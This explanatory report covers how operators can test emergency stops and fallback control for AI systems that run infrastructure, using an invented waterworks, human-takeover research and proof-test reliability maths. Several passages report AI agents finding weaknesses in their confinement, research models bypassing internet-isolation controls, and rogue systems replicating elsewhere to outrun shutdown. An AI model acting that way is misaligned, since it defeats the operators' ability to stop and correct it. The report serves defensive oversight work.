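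Even a prompt disconnection doesn't undo what the AI has already sent. Gulf News gives the example that stopping an AI agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system. At the waterworks, the AI might have sent a pump schedule for the next 24 hours, which the local controller would keep following after the AI was disconnected. A large valve may take several minutes to close, and its motor will finish the movement unless it receives a stop command. The control-room screen would show "AI off" throughout. The tester therefore has to load a schedule and set a valve moving before ordering the stop, then check whether the local controller discards the schedule and halts the valve.

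After the disconnection, the tester must also try to regain control of the pumps by imitating the AI's commands, using its credentials and every available route, including the supplier's maintenance connection. The local controller must reject all of these commands. A utility can test only the routes it knows about, so the test should begin with a list of everything that can send commands to the pumps.

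In its advice on agentic AI, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports the centre's warning that stopping the AI process may not be enough. Organisations may also need to restrict the agent's network access quickly and cut its communication with the infrastructure that runs the underlying model. Because an agent might find weaknesses in its own confinement, the centre recommended several layers of isolation and regular checks of how they are configured.

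The advice appeared as a blog post on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. Formal guidance will eventually replace it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC also warned organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model, because these can be bypassed or prove too weak. The advice covers AI agents in general, not infrastructure, so a water utility would have to work out for itself what "pulling the plug" means for a pump.

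A brake that waits for the AI to report its own error will miss cases where the AI is wrong but confident. Google's cooling controller discarded actions in which it had low confidence, which is useful but may not catch such errors. The AI should also have no means of changing the brake's settings or records. A narrow controller that only adjusts valves is unlikely to tamper with them, but the risk is more realistic with a general-purpose agent. Gulf News cites OpenAI's account of cybersecurity tests in July 2026, in which research models with reduced safeguards bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet.

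### Why cutting the power may not stop the AI

Switching off an AI system's electricity is also harder than it seems. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper from October 2026 by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could stop an out-of-control AI system this way both quickly and lawfully. It also identified on-site backup power as a physical obstacle, because in two recent events it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

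Cutting the grid supply to a data centre would set off its backup power. The same equipment took over in Virginia on 22 July 2026, though nobody was trying to shut the data centres down. A mechanical failure had put a power line out of service. The line's protective equipment worked properly, but data centres reacted to the voltage disturbance by switching to their own backup supplies. PJM, the regional grid operator, reported that about 3,800 megawatts left the grid without warning, the largest such event it had experienced. A smaller event, also unintended, had occurred in July 2024. NERC oversees grid reliability in North America, and its *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how batteries take over at once and, in a complete outage, last long enough to start a generator.

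The July 2026 event also shows that a sudden disconnection can spread. According to PJM, the loss of the first 2,970 megawatts raised the grid's voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM's staff had to reduce generation quickly to restore the balance. A test that recorded only whether the targeted machines had disconnected would have missed the second loss.

The waterworks test should check whether the pumps still respond to the AI's commands, not whether the AI's power supply is off. Cutting the power at the data centre might have no effect for hours, and cutting it at the pumping station would also disable the fallback controller. The paper's legal findings matter much less here, since a utility doesn't need a court order to disconnect its own pumps from a supplier's AI. Colgan and colleagues treat cutting the grid supply as the last of six steps, after measures such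 as disconnecting the network and revoking credentials, and consider it the most costly and least precise. They are concerned with a general-purpose system that has escaped human control, and say that cutting the power is unlikely to work if such a system can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can respond.

### Keeping the water flowing

Once the AI no longer controls the pumps, the simplest option would be to stop them. Pressure in the high district would then collapse almost at once. With the reservoir 40 per cent full and the town using 500 cubic metres an hour, the rest of the town would have less than five hours of water and would start using the firefighting reserve in under two and a half hours. Low pressure is also a health risk because dirty groundwater can seep into leaking pipes.

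Another option is to freeze every pump and valve at its last setting. This works for a few minutes, but if the AI had slowed the pumps for the night, they would still be running slowly when people got up to shower. Freezing the settings also preserves whatever mistake made the stop necessary. So the fallback controller has to take over, and the handover can also cause damage.

Water moving through a long pipe has a lot of momentum. If the flow changes suddenly, the pressure changes by roughly the density of water × the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe × the change in flow speed. With a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, a wave speed of about 1,000 metres a second and a flow that drops by 1 metre a second, the surge is 1,000,000 pascals, or 10 bar, which can burst a pipe. In a pipe 2 kilometres long, a change is sudden if it takes less than about four seconds, the time the wave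 needs to travel to the far end and back. The brake therefore has to shut the AI out within seconds but change the pump speeds gradually. The stop light doesn't show whether the pumps slowed gradually, because it would come on just as quickly if they had all stopped at once.

The transfer may also be incomplete. Suppose the utility added a valve after it bought the AI and never wrote a fallback rule for that valve. When the AI disconnects, nothing controls it. Yokkaichi had a similar problem because its normal control system couldn't run the two valves that the AI had taken over. A test has to list every pump and valve and check what controls each one after the handover.

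Even a complete transfer may not lead to a safe state. The old rules keep the high district at 4 bar, but if they rely on the same stuck sensor as the AI, they will also get a reading of 5 bar and slow the pumps. The district would then lose its water even though every earlier link had passed. The criterion in the table therefore relies on a separate gauge.

Holding the safe state takes longer to test. Suppose the town has grown since the utility wrote its fallback rules. On a hot day it now uses 800 cubic metres of water an hour, but under the rules only one pump runs, delivering 600, so the reservoir loses 200 cubic metres an hour. In a one-hour test it would fall from 40 per cent full to about 37 per cent, which looks harmless. After six hours it would be down to 20 per cent, the minimum for firefighting. A 24-hour test on a hot day would expose the problem, and so would a short test followed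 by this calculation.

The last step to test is bringing the AI back, which someone who just presses the button and resets it may never examine closely. The AI may return with readings from before the stop, or the network may deliver queued commands. In the example, the AI first runs for an hour without controlling anything, and staff compare its proposals with the real state of the network before they let it act. Power grids need similar care when large loads reconnect. NERC warned that uncontrolled reconnection could cause problems, and advised grid companies to agree in advance how quickly loads may return.

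### Where to run the test

The utility could test its brake in five settings, from a check of single parts to a full transfer on a busy morning. The table roughly describes the work involved in each.

| Setting | What it can show | Cost | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component check: press the button or compare one gauge with another | That a single part works | A technician's time | Slight, provided the technician reconnects everything |
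| Simulator: software versions of the pumps, pipes and controllers | How the fallback rules cope with hundreds of faults and patterns of demand | Expensive to build and keep accurate, cheap for each run | None to the water supply, but an inaccurate model gives false confidence |
| Hardware-in-the-loop rig: a real local controller connected to simulated pumps and pipes | Real response times, and whether the real equipment rejects late commands | Duplicate equipment and specialist staff | None to the supply if the rig is separate from the live network |
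| Live transfer at low load: a real handover when the town uses little water | That the real pumps, valves, network and staff can complete the chain | Staff time and some lost energy savings | A pressure surge or discoloured water, with hours of stored water in reserve |
| Live transfer under stress: a real handover at peak demand or with a pump out of service | That the fallback copes when the job is hardest | Standby crews, notice to customers and possibly compensation | Real loss of pressure, with little time to recover |

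CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend similar stages. Operators should begin on equipment designed for testing, where simple set-ups let them repeat tests quickly, then move to more realistic systems, including hardware in the loop. They should test the AI in live operation only after enough testing elsewhere. The agencies add that software versions of controllers can speed up the work when a test doesn't need to model physical effects. At the waterworks, a software version might be enough to check whether the local controller rejects late commands, but not to check for a pressure surge.

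These stages are for testing the AI system. For the brake, the agencies tell operators to have failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. They want AI systems to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations", and operators to plan how to bypass or replace a failed one. They don't set time limits or pass marks for these measures, so a utility that followed the principles would still have to write its own version of the first table above.

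Component checks are the easiest way to fill in such a table, but problems can arise between parts that each work correctly. NERC found one in the Virginia event of July 2024. After a fault on a power line, automatic controls tried three times from each end to reconnect it, which caused six short voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many of the data centres nearby were set to switch to backup power after about three disturbances in a minute and stay there until someone manually reconnected them. Of the 1,500 megawatts of demand lost, about 1,260 left the grid at the third dip and didn't return for hours. The line's controls and the data centres' counters could have passed separate tests every time without revealing the problem.

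A simulator or rig can combine such parts cheaply, but only if its builders know about them. If nobody had told the builders about the counters, the simulated data centres would have stayed connected. Live tests don't depend on that knowledge because all the real equipment is there.

Live tests are limited too, because they usually start in good conditions. The AI is working, the reservoir is comfortably full, and staff can put the AI back in charge if the handover goes badly. In a real emergency, the AI may already have drained the reservoir or set valves badly, and staff can't hand control back to it. The rig is a better place to practise for this, because the tester can start with the reservoir at 25 per cent and a sensor stuck, and see whether the fallback recovers.

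Timing the test is also awkward, because the town uses the least water at around three in the morning, when the fewest people are on duty to deal with a mistake. The NCSC suggested that organisations might first run experiments with AI agents in office hours, when people can watch more closely, and move to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. For the waterworks, a quiet weekday afternoon would be a sensible time for the first test.

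A live test under stress is harder to justify. A handover at the morning peak gives the best evidence, but it could cut off the supply the brake is meant to protect. Most utilities would do better to run stress tests on the rig and live tests at low load, then use the live results to correct the rig's model. Even then, a model that matches the pipes on a quiet afternoon may be wrong about a hot morning. The utility can reduce this uncertainty by learning from accidents. If the AI's network fails during a busy morning and the fallback takes over, the event can serve as a stress test, as long as the equipment recorded the times and pressures.

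### Which changes call for a new test

Some changes should trigger a test straight away, in addition to the regular tests covered in a later section. The utility can limit this extra test to the links that the change could affect.

A *model update* may change how the AI runs the pumps, and therefore the conditions in which the fallback has to take over. It may also introduce new kinds of command. After each update, the utility should repeat the disconnection and the transfer, first on the rig and then live at low load, and record the model version with each result. An AI that keeps learning in use has no clear moment of update, so its brake tests need a stricter rule than the one the EU's AI Act sets for planned changes. The utility could require a new test whenever the AI runs the network outside the conditions that earlier tests covered, for instance by letting the reservoir fall lower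 than in any earlier test.

A *new sensor* mainly affects detection and the safe state. The engineer should freeze its signal, as in the first test, and find out which of the AI, the alarm and the fallback controller read it. An inexpensive replacement that feeds all three could remove the independence they had in the original design.

*Altered limits* are easy to overlook because they may be a single number on a settings page, and changing that number leaves the button, the wiring and the software as they were when they last passed. Suppose the utility lets the AI run the reservoir down to 25 per cent instead of 40 per cent to save more electricity. On the hot day described earlier, the fallback would then take over with only 300 cubic metres above the firefighting minimum. At a loss of 200 cubic metres an hour, staff would have an hour and a half to find more water, compared with six hours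 under the old limit.

Other changes may not look like changes to the AI. A new network switch could put the stop signal and the AI's commands on the same cable. The supplier might move the AI to another data centre or add a second maintenance connection. A new housing estate could add more demand than the fallback rules can handle. The people who approve such changes often work in different departments from those who look after the brake, so the utility's approval form for any change at the site should include a question about which links of the chain the change could affect.

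## Can the people on duty take over when the AI is disconnected?

Control-room staff can disconnect an AI controller successfully and then find that they cannot run the process without it. They may not have run it by hand for a year and may have only a vague idea of what the plant is doing at that moment. There may also be fewer of them, since an AI that works well gives management a reason to cut shifts. Testing the equipment doesn't reveal these problems, so the staff's ability to take over needs a separate test.

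### Why a good AI makes takeover harder

Bainbridge's classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discussed industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave people the remaining tasks, which often include taking over when the automation fails. But people get worse at taking over when they stop practising.

An experienced operator can change a setting by hand and bring the process smoothly to its new level with a few adjustments. An operator who is out of practice overshoots, then corrects too far, so the process swings around the target. They also can't easily tell whether a fault in the plant or their own control is causing the swings. A takeover requires more skill than an ordinary shift because something has usually already gone wrong.

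Operators' knowledge of the plant fades too. Bainbridge argued that people remember what they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves by running it and seeing the results. The first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand, and she worried that their successors would lack that experience. A plant that installs an AI controller today could therefore have a good manual fallback for some years, then lose it as its experienced operators retire, even if the equipment stays the same.

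Even skilled staff need to know what the plant is doing now to take over. Bainbridge reported that people about to take manual control might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Staff who have been watching an AI may not have that feel, and telling them to watch more closely won't help. She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making staff write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

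Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. At the invented waterworks, the AI could pump harder to make up for a leaking main, and staff would see normal pressure until the pumps reached their limit. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. Operators who follow the cybersecurity agencies' advice that AI should "fail gracefully" should therefore make the pumps change speed gently but still give staff an unmistakable alarm.

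Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Strauch's later tribute, also called *Ironies of Automation*, cites accidents that illustrate the issues she raised and describes them as still unresolved. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) takes her idea that a solution can make a problem worse and applies it to the usual remedies, including training and procedures. A thick takeover manual could be an example. Written procedures can't cover every case, as Bainbridge noted, so staff who have learned only to follow them won't know what to do in a situation the manual leaves out.

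### What recent studies have measured

There still seems to be no published experiment in which control-room staff took over a plant from an AI controller. The closest recent evidence comes from medicine, aviation and driving.

A brake test has to measure how people perform with the AI switched off, as Budzyń and colleagues (2025) did with experienced doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of evidence on AI and human judgment, the doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 per cent before their clinics adopted AI assistance to 22.4 per cent afterwards. However, the study was observational, so other differences between the two periods may explain some of the fall. An earlier randomised trial had also found that this class of AI did not improve detection,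 which complicates the explanation that doctors came to depend on it.

Research on pilots suggests which skills to test. The same review summarises work by Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that automation left pilots' hand skills largely intact but made them worse at staying aware of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Their minds also wandered more. Bainbridge was more pessimistic about hand skills, and the pilot findings may not apply to an AI-run plant, because pilots still fly by hand for part of many flights while plant staff may never touch the controls. If the findings do apply, a drill that only asks staff to turn the right valve will test the skill they are least likely to have lost.

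*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) examines the first moments after drivers take over from automation. Drivers sat in the cockpit of a real car surrounded by a projected road. A touchscreen prompted them to take over, and sensors recorded their steering, braking and throttle 60 times a second. A water utility could use the same method by logging every adjustment in the first minutes after a handover and looking for the overshooting that Bainbridge described. The experiment is less useful for estimating how long staff need to take over, because a driver who gets a prompt knows at once what to do, but control-room staff may first have to work out what has gone wrong.

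*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes the field evidence for lost skill as one contested observational study, a template from aviation and some small or correlational findings, and notes that a large body of research on earlier technologies points against such a loss. An operator therefore has no good grounds to assume that its staff have either lost or kept the ability to take over, but it can find out fairly cheaply by testing them.

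### How nuclear regulators test crews

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already reviews tests of this kind. Under its 2012 guidance, the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, a company seeking approval for a reactor design should run an "integrated system validation". Real crews work through emergencies on a simulator that closely copies the control room, including its alarms, noise, lighting and data delays. The company sets pass and fail measures for each scenario in advance. It also records how long tasks take, what the crew gets wrong or leaves out, and how well the crew's understanding of the plant matches its real condition.

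Much of the guidance aims to prevent misleadingly good results. The people who run the validation should never have worked on the design. The crews should be people who will use the control room, not trainers or engineers, and the company should not pick them for their good record or train them on the chosen scenarios. The company should test the smallest permitted shift crew as well as the usual one. The NRC also warns that testers may give crews subtle cues, and that crews may try harder because they know someone is watching.

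A small water utility couldn't afford the kind of simulator nuclear plants use, but following the rules for choosing people would cost it very little. Bainbridge also thought that a very primitive simulator could teach operators the basic behaviour of a process, and that they needed an expensive one only to learn fast, accurate reactions.

The NRC intends this validation for new designs and for modifications that change what staff do, not as a yearly check. Its review plan for reactor licences includes replacing automatic actions with manual ones as an example of a change that can call for a human-factors review. By analogy, an operator that relies on its staff to take over when the AI is disconnected should validate that arrangement before the AI goes live.

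US regulations require people who operate a reactor to pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each retraining programme, which can last up to two years (eCFR). The simulator tests date from a 1987 rule change (Federal Register, 1994). Under the standard programme, staff also practise some tasks every year, such as controlling the water supply to the steam generators by hand during start-up, and others every two years. They can do many of these on a simulator.

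To keep their licence active, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before returning to normal duty. This rule would not transfer well to infrastructure controlled by AI, because a shift at a waterworks would count towards the quota even if the AI did everything. An equivalent rule would have to count hours spent running the process by hand.

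Tests can be less frequent than yearly, even in the nuclear industry. A newer set of reactor rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, allows up to 24 months between requalification examinations. The NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing rules in July 2026, so the details may change.

### Forty minutes of water

People also have to take over in time. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) sets out a way to check this for jobs that staff do outside the control room after a fire, such as walking to a valve and turning it by hand. An action is feasible if staff can complete it before harm occurs. It is reliable only if different crews can do so dependably in varying conditions. One success in three attempts would show that an action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

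Staff at the waterworks have a similar job, because one valve there has no fallback rule. Suppose this valve fills a small tank that supplies cooling water to a factory, which runs day and night and uses water at a steady rate. If the AI closes the valve just before being disconnected, someone has to open it by hand within 40 minutes, which is how long a full tank lasts.

| Step (invented figures, in minutes) | Weekday afternoon | Night |
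|---|---|---|
| Work out that nothing is refilling the tank | 6 | 6 |
| Get a technician to the valve | 10 | 20 |
| Open the valve by hand and restore the flow | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 28 | 41 |
| Left over from 40 | 12 | −1 |

In the afternoon a technician is already on site, and the takeover succeeds with 12 minutes to spare. At night the technician has to drive in from home and work alone in the dark, and the tank runs dry a minute before the water returns.

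Even the afternoon result leaves less spare time than it seems to. A real emergency can bring delays that a demonstration doesn't include, such as a locked door, a stiff valve wheel or a faulty radio, and some crews are slower than others. In 2004, a panel of six experts estimated how much time to add for these delays and differences. In one example, the steps took 24 minutes in a demonstration, and the experts' estimates for a real fire ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. They concluded that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time.

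By that standard, the utility would need 56 minutes of stored water in the afternoon and 82 at night. The factor of two is based on expert judgment about fires in nuclear plants, not on measurements, and the NRC does not treat it as a fixed rule. The utility should still allow some margin. Bainbridge's range for getting a feel for a process starts at 15 minutes. If the utility's staff needed that long to understand the situation, the afternoon takeover would take 37 minutes instead of 28.

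When a demonstration fails, the NRC expects the plant to change the procedure or find a solution that doesn't depend on people. The utility could keep a technician on site at night, which would cut the total to 31 minutes. It could also fit a motor to the valve so that staff can open it from the control room, or write the missing fallback rule.

### Drills with and without warning

The utility might never discover the night-time problem if it announced its drills and held them in the afternoon. Staff who know what is coming might recognise the fault in 2 minutes. The technician, already waiting near the valve, might reach it in 3 minutes and open it in another 10 because a colleague greased it the day before. The utility would record a takeover time of 15 minutes. Even doubled, that is well within the 40 minutes available, so the result would not reveal that the same takeover fails at night.

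The NRC's guidance on manual actions rules out most of these advantages. A randomly selected crew of the smallest permitted size should carry out the demonstration. Plants should not choose their most recently trained crew and let it prepare, or fix a stiff valve just for the demonstration. People who would have to come from elsewhere should start as far away as is reasonable, and the timing should allow for them to finish what they were doing.

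All of this can be done in an announced drill. But a drill can't measure how quickly people notice a problem if they already know about it. This case for surprise rests mainly on common sense, since there seems to be little published research comparing announced and unannounced takeover drills.

But an unannounced live drill could do real harm. To protect the factory, the utility would have to post someone at the valve to step in. Opening the valve at night takes 15 minutes, so this person would have to start opening it 25 minutes into the drill. The technician on call would arrive a minute later, so the drill would end before they had touched the valve.

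A safer version leaves the AI in control and the tank filling normally. One night, without warning, a tester puts a simulated alarm on the control-room screen and times how long it takes for the technician to reach the valve. The utility times the valve work separately, when the tank is out of service for maintenance. The NRC likewise prefers to time an action during a shutdown if staff can't safely perform it on a running plant. Adding the two times gives an estimate for the whole takeover without risking the factory's supply. It doesn't show how the technician would cope with a tank that is actually running dry.

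Surprise drills have other drawbacks. The technician loses sleep, the utility pays overtime, and the alarm may distract staff from a real fault elsewhere. After several drills, staff may assume that a real alarm is another drill. A supervisor who knows about the drill can call it off, and holding only one or two a year limits the disruption. Announced drills still help teach people the steps, but the utility shouldn't use response times from them as evidence that it can manage at night.

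### Running by hand for longer

Staff who open the valve in time may still be unable to run the network for a week while the supplier repairs the AI. Keeping one control-room seat staffed around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. If manual running needs two people on every shift, the utility needs at least 8.4 people. A utility that had cut its team to five because the AI worked so well might get through a weekend on overtime, but probably not a week. The utility can check whether it has enough staff from the rota, without disconnecting the AI.

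Other weaknesses appear only when people do the work. Bainbridge suggested letting staff control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator where that was unrealistic. At the waterworks, running one eight-hour shift a week by hand would be a reasonable compromise. There are 21 such shifts in a week, so the utility would give up roughly 5 per cent of the AI's energy savings. If five crews took turns, each would run the network by hand about every five weeks.

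Manual running costs more where the AI saves more, as it does with steam at the Yokkaichi chemical plant. It also adds risk, because staff who are out of practice have to relearn on a live process. A utility can start with quiet shifts, keep the AI ready to take back control, and lengthen the manual periods as staff improve. An occasional manual run of 24 hours or more would also test whether one shift can hand over to the next without the AI.

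Manual running on quiet days gives staff little practice in diagnosing faults, the kind of skill that had weakened among the pilots. To practise it, they need a simulator, or at least exercises in which the trainer knows the fault and they don't. Bainbridge cautioned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of a fixed response to each fault.

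### When people are too slow

People shouldn't be the fallback for the fastest failures. A pressure surge at the waterworks could burst a pipe before anyone had finished reading the alarm. Bainbridge thought that failures this fast needed a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. When a failure is slightly slower, staff who have practised a few actions until they can do them without thinking can sometimes delay the damage.

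If an automatic fallback takes over, staff no longer have to run the pumps in the first minutes, but they do have to notice whether the fallback controller is running them properly. A tester could introduce a fault on a simulator, such as stopping the fallback from starting a second pump on a hot day, and time how long staff take to notice that the reservoir is falling. Some runs should contain no fault, to check that staff leave a working fallback alone. Nuclear staff already practise something similar, since their two-year list of events includes a malfunction of an automatic control system.

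Bainbridge's argument also applies to automatic fallback, because watching a fallback controller that nearly always works is as dull as watching the AI. The main benefit of automatic fallback is giving people more time. If the utility wrote a rule to keep the factory's tank filled, staff might have several hours to deal with any remaining problem, and a technician who needed 41 minutes at night would be quick enough.

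In some processes, neither people nor a simple automatic control can act in time. Bainbridge advised against building such a process if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. An operator considering an AI controller has the milder option of leaving that part of the process under its existing controls.

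## How often must a brake be tested, and what does a run of passes prove?

How often an operator should test its brake depends mostly on how quickly hidden failures build up and how many of them the test would find. If the brake's parts wear slowly, a thorough yearly test may be enough, but a superficial monthly test may not be. Even after twelve monthly passes in a row, an operator can't rule out, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that the brake fails in one emergency out of five.

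Engineers developed the calculations behind these statements for places such as chemical plants and nuclear power stations. The calculations work well for the relays, wires and valves in an AI controller's brake, but less well for its software.

### Working out the interval

The calculation starts with the rate of hidden dangerous failures, written λ (the Greek letter lambda). Suppose the invented waterworks has a type of brake that develops such a failure about once in 50 years, so λ is 0.02 a year. Just after a test, once staff have repaired anything they found, the brake works. After t years, the chance that a hidden failure has occurred is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. The chance therefore climbs steadily from zero to about λT just before the next test, where T is the interval between tests. An emergency could come at any moment in between, so the average chance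 of failure is half the maximum:

PFD ≈ λT/2

With yearly tests, the average PFD is 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01, so the brake fails in one emergency out of 100. With quarterly tests it is 0.0025, or one in 400.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, expects chemical companies to do this kind of calculation. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* refers them to two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries. A company should show that the average PFD is low enough for the risk, given the reliability of the components and the frequency of the proof tests. HSE's *Discipline guidance* tells its assessors to check the test frequency, how the company derived it,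 and how the company justified any departure from the standards.

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. For devices needed no more than once a year, SIL 1 covers average PFDs between 1 and 10 per cent, and each of the three higher levels is ten times stricter than the one below. The brake with a shared sensor described earlier had a PFD of about 21 per cent, which is too high even for SIL 1. Wood notes in *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* that there is very little guidance on devices that fall below SIL 1 but still contribute to safety.

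To choose a test interval, the utility also needs to know how often it will need the brake and how often it can accept a failure. Suppose staff have to stop the AI in an emergency about once every two years, and the utility and its regulator would accept one failed stop every hundred years. The brake may then fail in one emergency in 50, which is a PFD of 0.02. Setting λT/2 equal to 0.02 gives a test interval of two years.

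Testing more often than that would lower the PFD further, but only up to a point. Suppose technicians have to bypass part of the brake for four hours during each test while the AI stays in charge. Monthly tests would leave the waterworks without a working brake for 48 hours a year, or 0.55 per cent of the time. Adding the average PFD from hidden failures brings the total to about 0.006, which is worse than about 0.004 for quarterly tests. The utility can avoid the problem by handing the pumps to the fallback controller for those four hours.

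### Failures that the test can't find

The two-year interval is right only if the test finds every hidden failure, and HSE has observed that proof tests sometimes don't. A test would destroy some components, such as the canisters that release powder to suppress an explosion. Staff can't test other components in the usual way while the process is running, or without putting themselves in danger. Some kinds of failure are impossible to test for directly, and sometimes the test method is too weak.

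A test can easily miss a fault when a brake has backup parts. Suppose the waterworks has two stop relays, either of which can shut the AI out. If one sticks, the stop button still works and the brake passes its test. Technicians have to test each relay separately to discover that the brake no longer has a backup.

Test coverage, written C, brings these missed failures into the calculation. The test finds a share C of the hidden failures, and these can persist for at most one test interval. The rest can build up until someone replaces or completely overhauls the brake, after a service life of L years. The average PFD is then

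PFD ≈ CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2

The table applies this to the waterworks brake, with λ = 0.02 a year and a service life of ten years.

| Test coverage | Yearly tests | Quarterly tests | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.010 | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |
| 90% | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| 70% | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

At 70 per cent coverage, going from one test a year to twelve reduces the PFD only from 0.037 to 0.031. Failures that the test can't find contribute 0.03 by themselves, so testing more often can't bring the PFD down to the target of 0.02. At 90 per cent coverage, one test a year is enough. The utility should therefore pay for a better test before it pays for more frequent ones. For example, it could check each relay separately, or freeze a sensor's signal as well as pressing the button. It could also overhaul the brake more often. An overhaul every five years, with yearly tests at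 70 per cent coverage, would bring the PFD to 0.022.

This calculation's weak point is the coverage figure, which engineers can't get from test records. If a utility believes its coverage is 90 per cent but it is really 70 per cent, its PFD is 0.037 instead of 0.019. The utility may never notice, because it would see a similar run of passes either way. Engineers can estimate coverage by listing the ways each part could fail and working out which the test would detect. Testers can also measure it with seeded faults, which a later section discusses.

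The failure rate is uncertain too. Makers of valves and relays can draw on records from large numbers of similar devices. There are no comparable public records for complete brakes on AI controllers, so an operator would have to add up figures for the parts and guess the rest. If the true rate were twice the estimate, every figure in the table would roughly double.

### What passes prove on their own

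When nobody knows the failure rate, an operator might hope to infer it from the test results. Suppose the brake's true PFD is p. If the tests are independent and realistic, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 per cent confident that the PFD is below p, the operator needs enough passes that a brake with a PFD of p or worse would have no more than a 5 per cent chance of achieving them:

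n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is about 3 divided by p. The table gives the exact numbers and the time it takes to collect the passes, in monthly live tests or on an automated rig that tests every ten minutes.

| PFD to rule out | Passes needed, with no failures | Monthly live tests | Automated rig |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or worse | 29 | 2.4 years | 5 hours |
| 1% or worse | 299 | 25 years | 2 days |
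| 0.1% or worse | 2,995 | 250 years | 3 weeks |

If the brake fails one test, the operator needs 473 tests instead of 299 to rule out a PFD of 1 per cent. That figure assumes the brake is left unchanged, but staff ought to repair it, and they can't simply count the earlier passes as evidence about the repaired version.

The earlier formula gave a PFD of 0.0025 for quarterly tests because it uses a failure rate that engineers already know from other devices. In that calculation, the tests only keep hidden failures from lasting too long. Without a known failure rate, an operator would have to establish it from passes alone, which takes far more tests. Four quarterly passes can't even rule out a PFD of 50 per cent. An operator that claims a low PFD should therefore say where its failure rate came from, as well as how many tests the brake has passed.

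The operator can learn more from the same number of tests by recording measurements, not just passes. At the waterworks, the fallback controller must take over every pump and valve within 60 seconds. If the last three handovers took 30, 38 and 47 seconds, all three passed, but they are getting slower and may soon exceed the limit. The test procedure in Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests* includes evaluating current and previous results.

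The rig can run thousands of disconnections and handovers to simulated pumps in a few weeks, but these runs test only the automatic parts of the brake. They don't show whether a tired shift supervisor will decide to stop the AI within three minutes, and nobody could put the same supervisor through 299 realistic surprise tests.

### Why the numbers are less reliable for AI

The required number of passes is valid only if the tests are a fair sample of the emergencies the brake will face. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) sets two conditions for such tests. Each kind of situation must come up as often in testing as in real operation, and the tester must have a reliable way to tell whether the device responded correctly. The paper cites a reactor protection system as a case where engineers have tested this way. A waterworks that has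 never had an AI emergency would struggle to meet the first condition, because it doesn't know how often each kind will occur.

Tests that are all alike can badly understate how often a brake fails. Suppose the fallback rules fail on hot mornings, and one emergency in twenty happens on a hot morning. The brake's PFD is then at least 5 per cent. If the utility holds every test on a quiet weekday afternoon, it is in effect repeating one test. It can still record 299 passes and claim with 95 per cent confidence that the PFD is below 1 per cent. If it had instead picked the conditions at random, with hot mornings in one test out of twenty, the chance of 299 passes in a row would have been less than one in four million.

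The fault in this example also breaks the assumption behind λT/2, which is that failures happen at unpredictable moments. A corroding relay can fail at any time, so regular tests limit how long it stays broken. The fallback rules have been inadequate for hot mornings since the town outgrew them, and will remain so until someone rewrites them. Safety engineers call this a systematic failure. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, defines it as a failure with a definite cause that people can eliminate only by changing the design, the procedures or something similar. To find such a failure, the utility has to test a wider range of situations, because repeating the same test more often won't reveal it.

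Software brings more failures of this kind. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained that engineers can often test a mechanical part under more strain than it will undergo in use. If a cable holds two tonnes, it will hold one. Software has no such continuity, because its failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events. A brake that works with the reservoir at 30 per cent and at 50 per cent could still fail at 40 per cent if two rules conflict at that level.

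Updates also mean that earlier passes may come from a version of the system that is no longer in use. ISO/IEC warns that continuously improving an AI model undermines the evidence from earlier verification, because the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. If the supplier updates the AI every three months, the utility can complete only three monthly tests of each version. However, the utility only has to discard passes for links that the update could affect, so passes for an unchanged stop relay still count.

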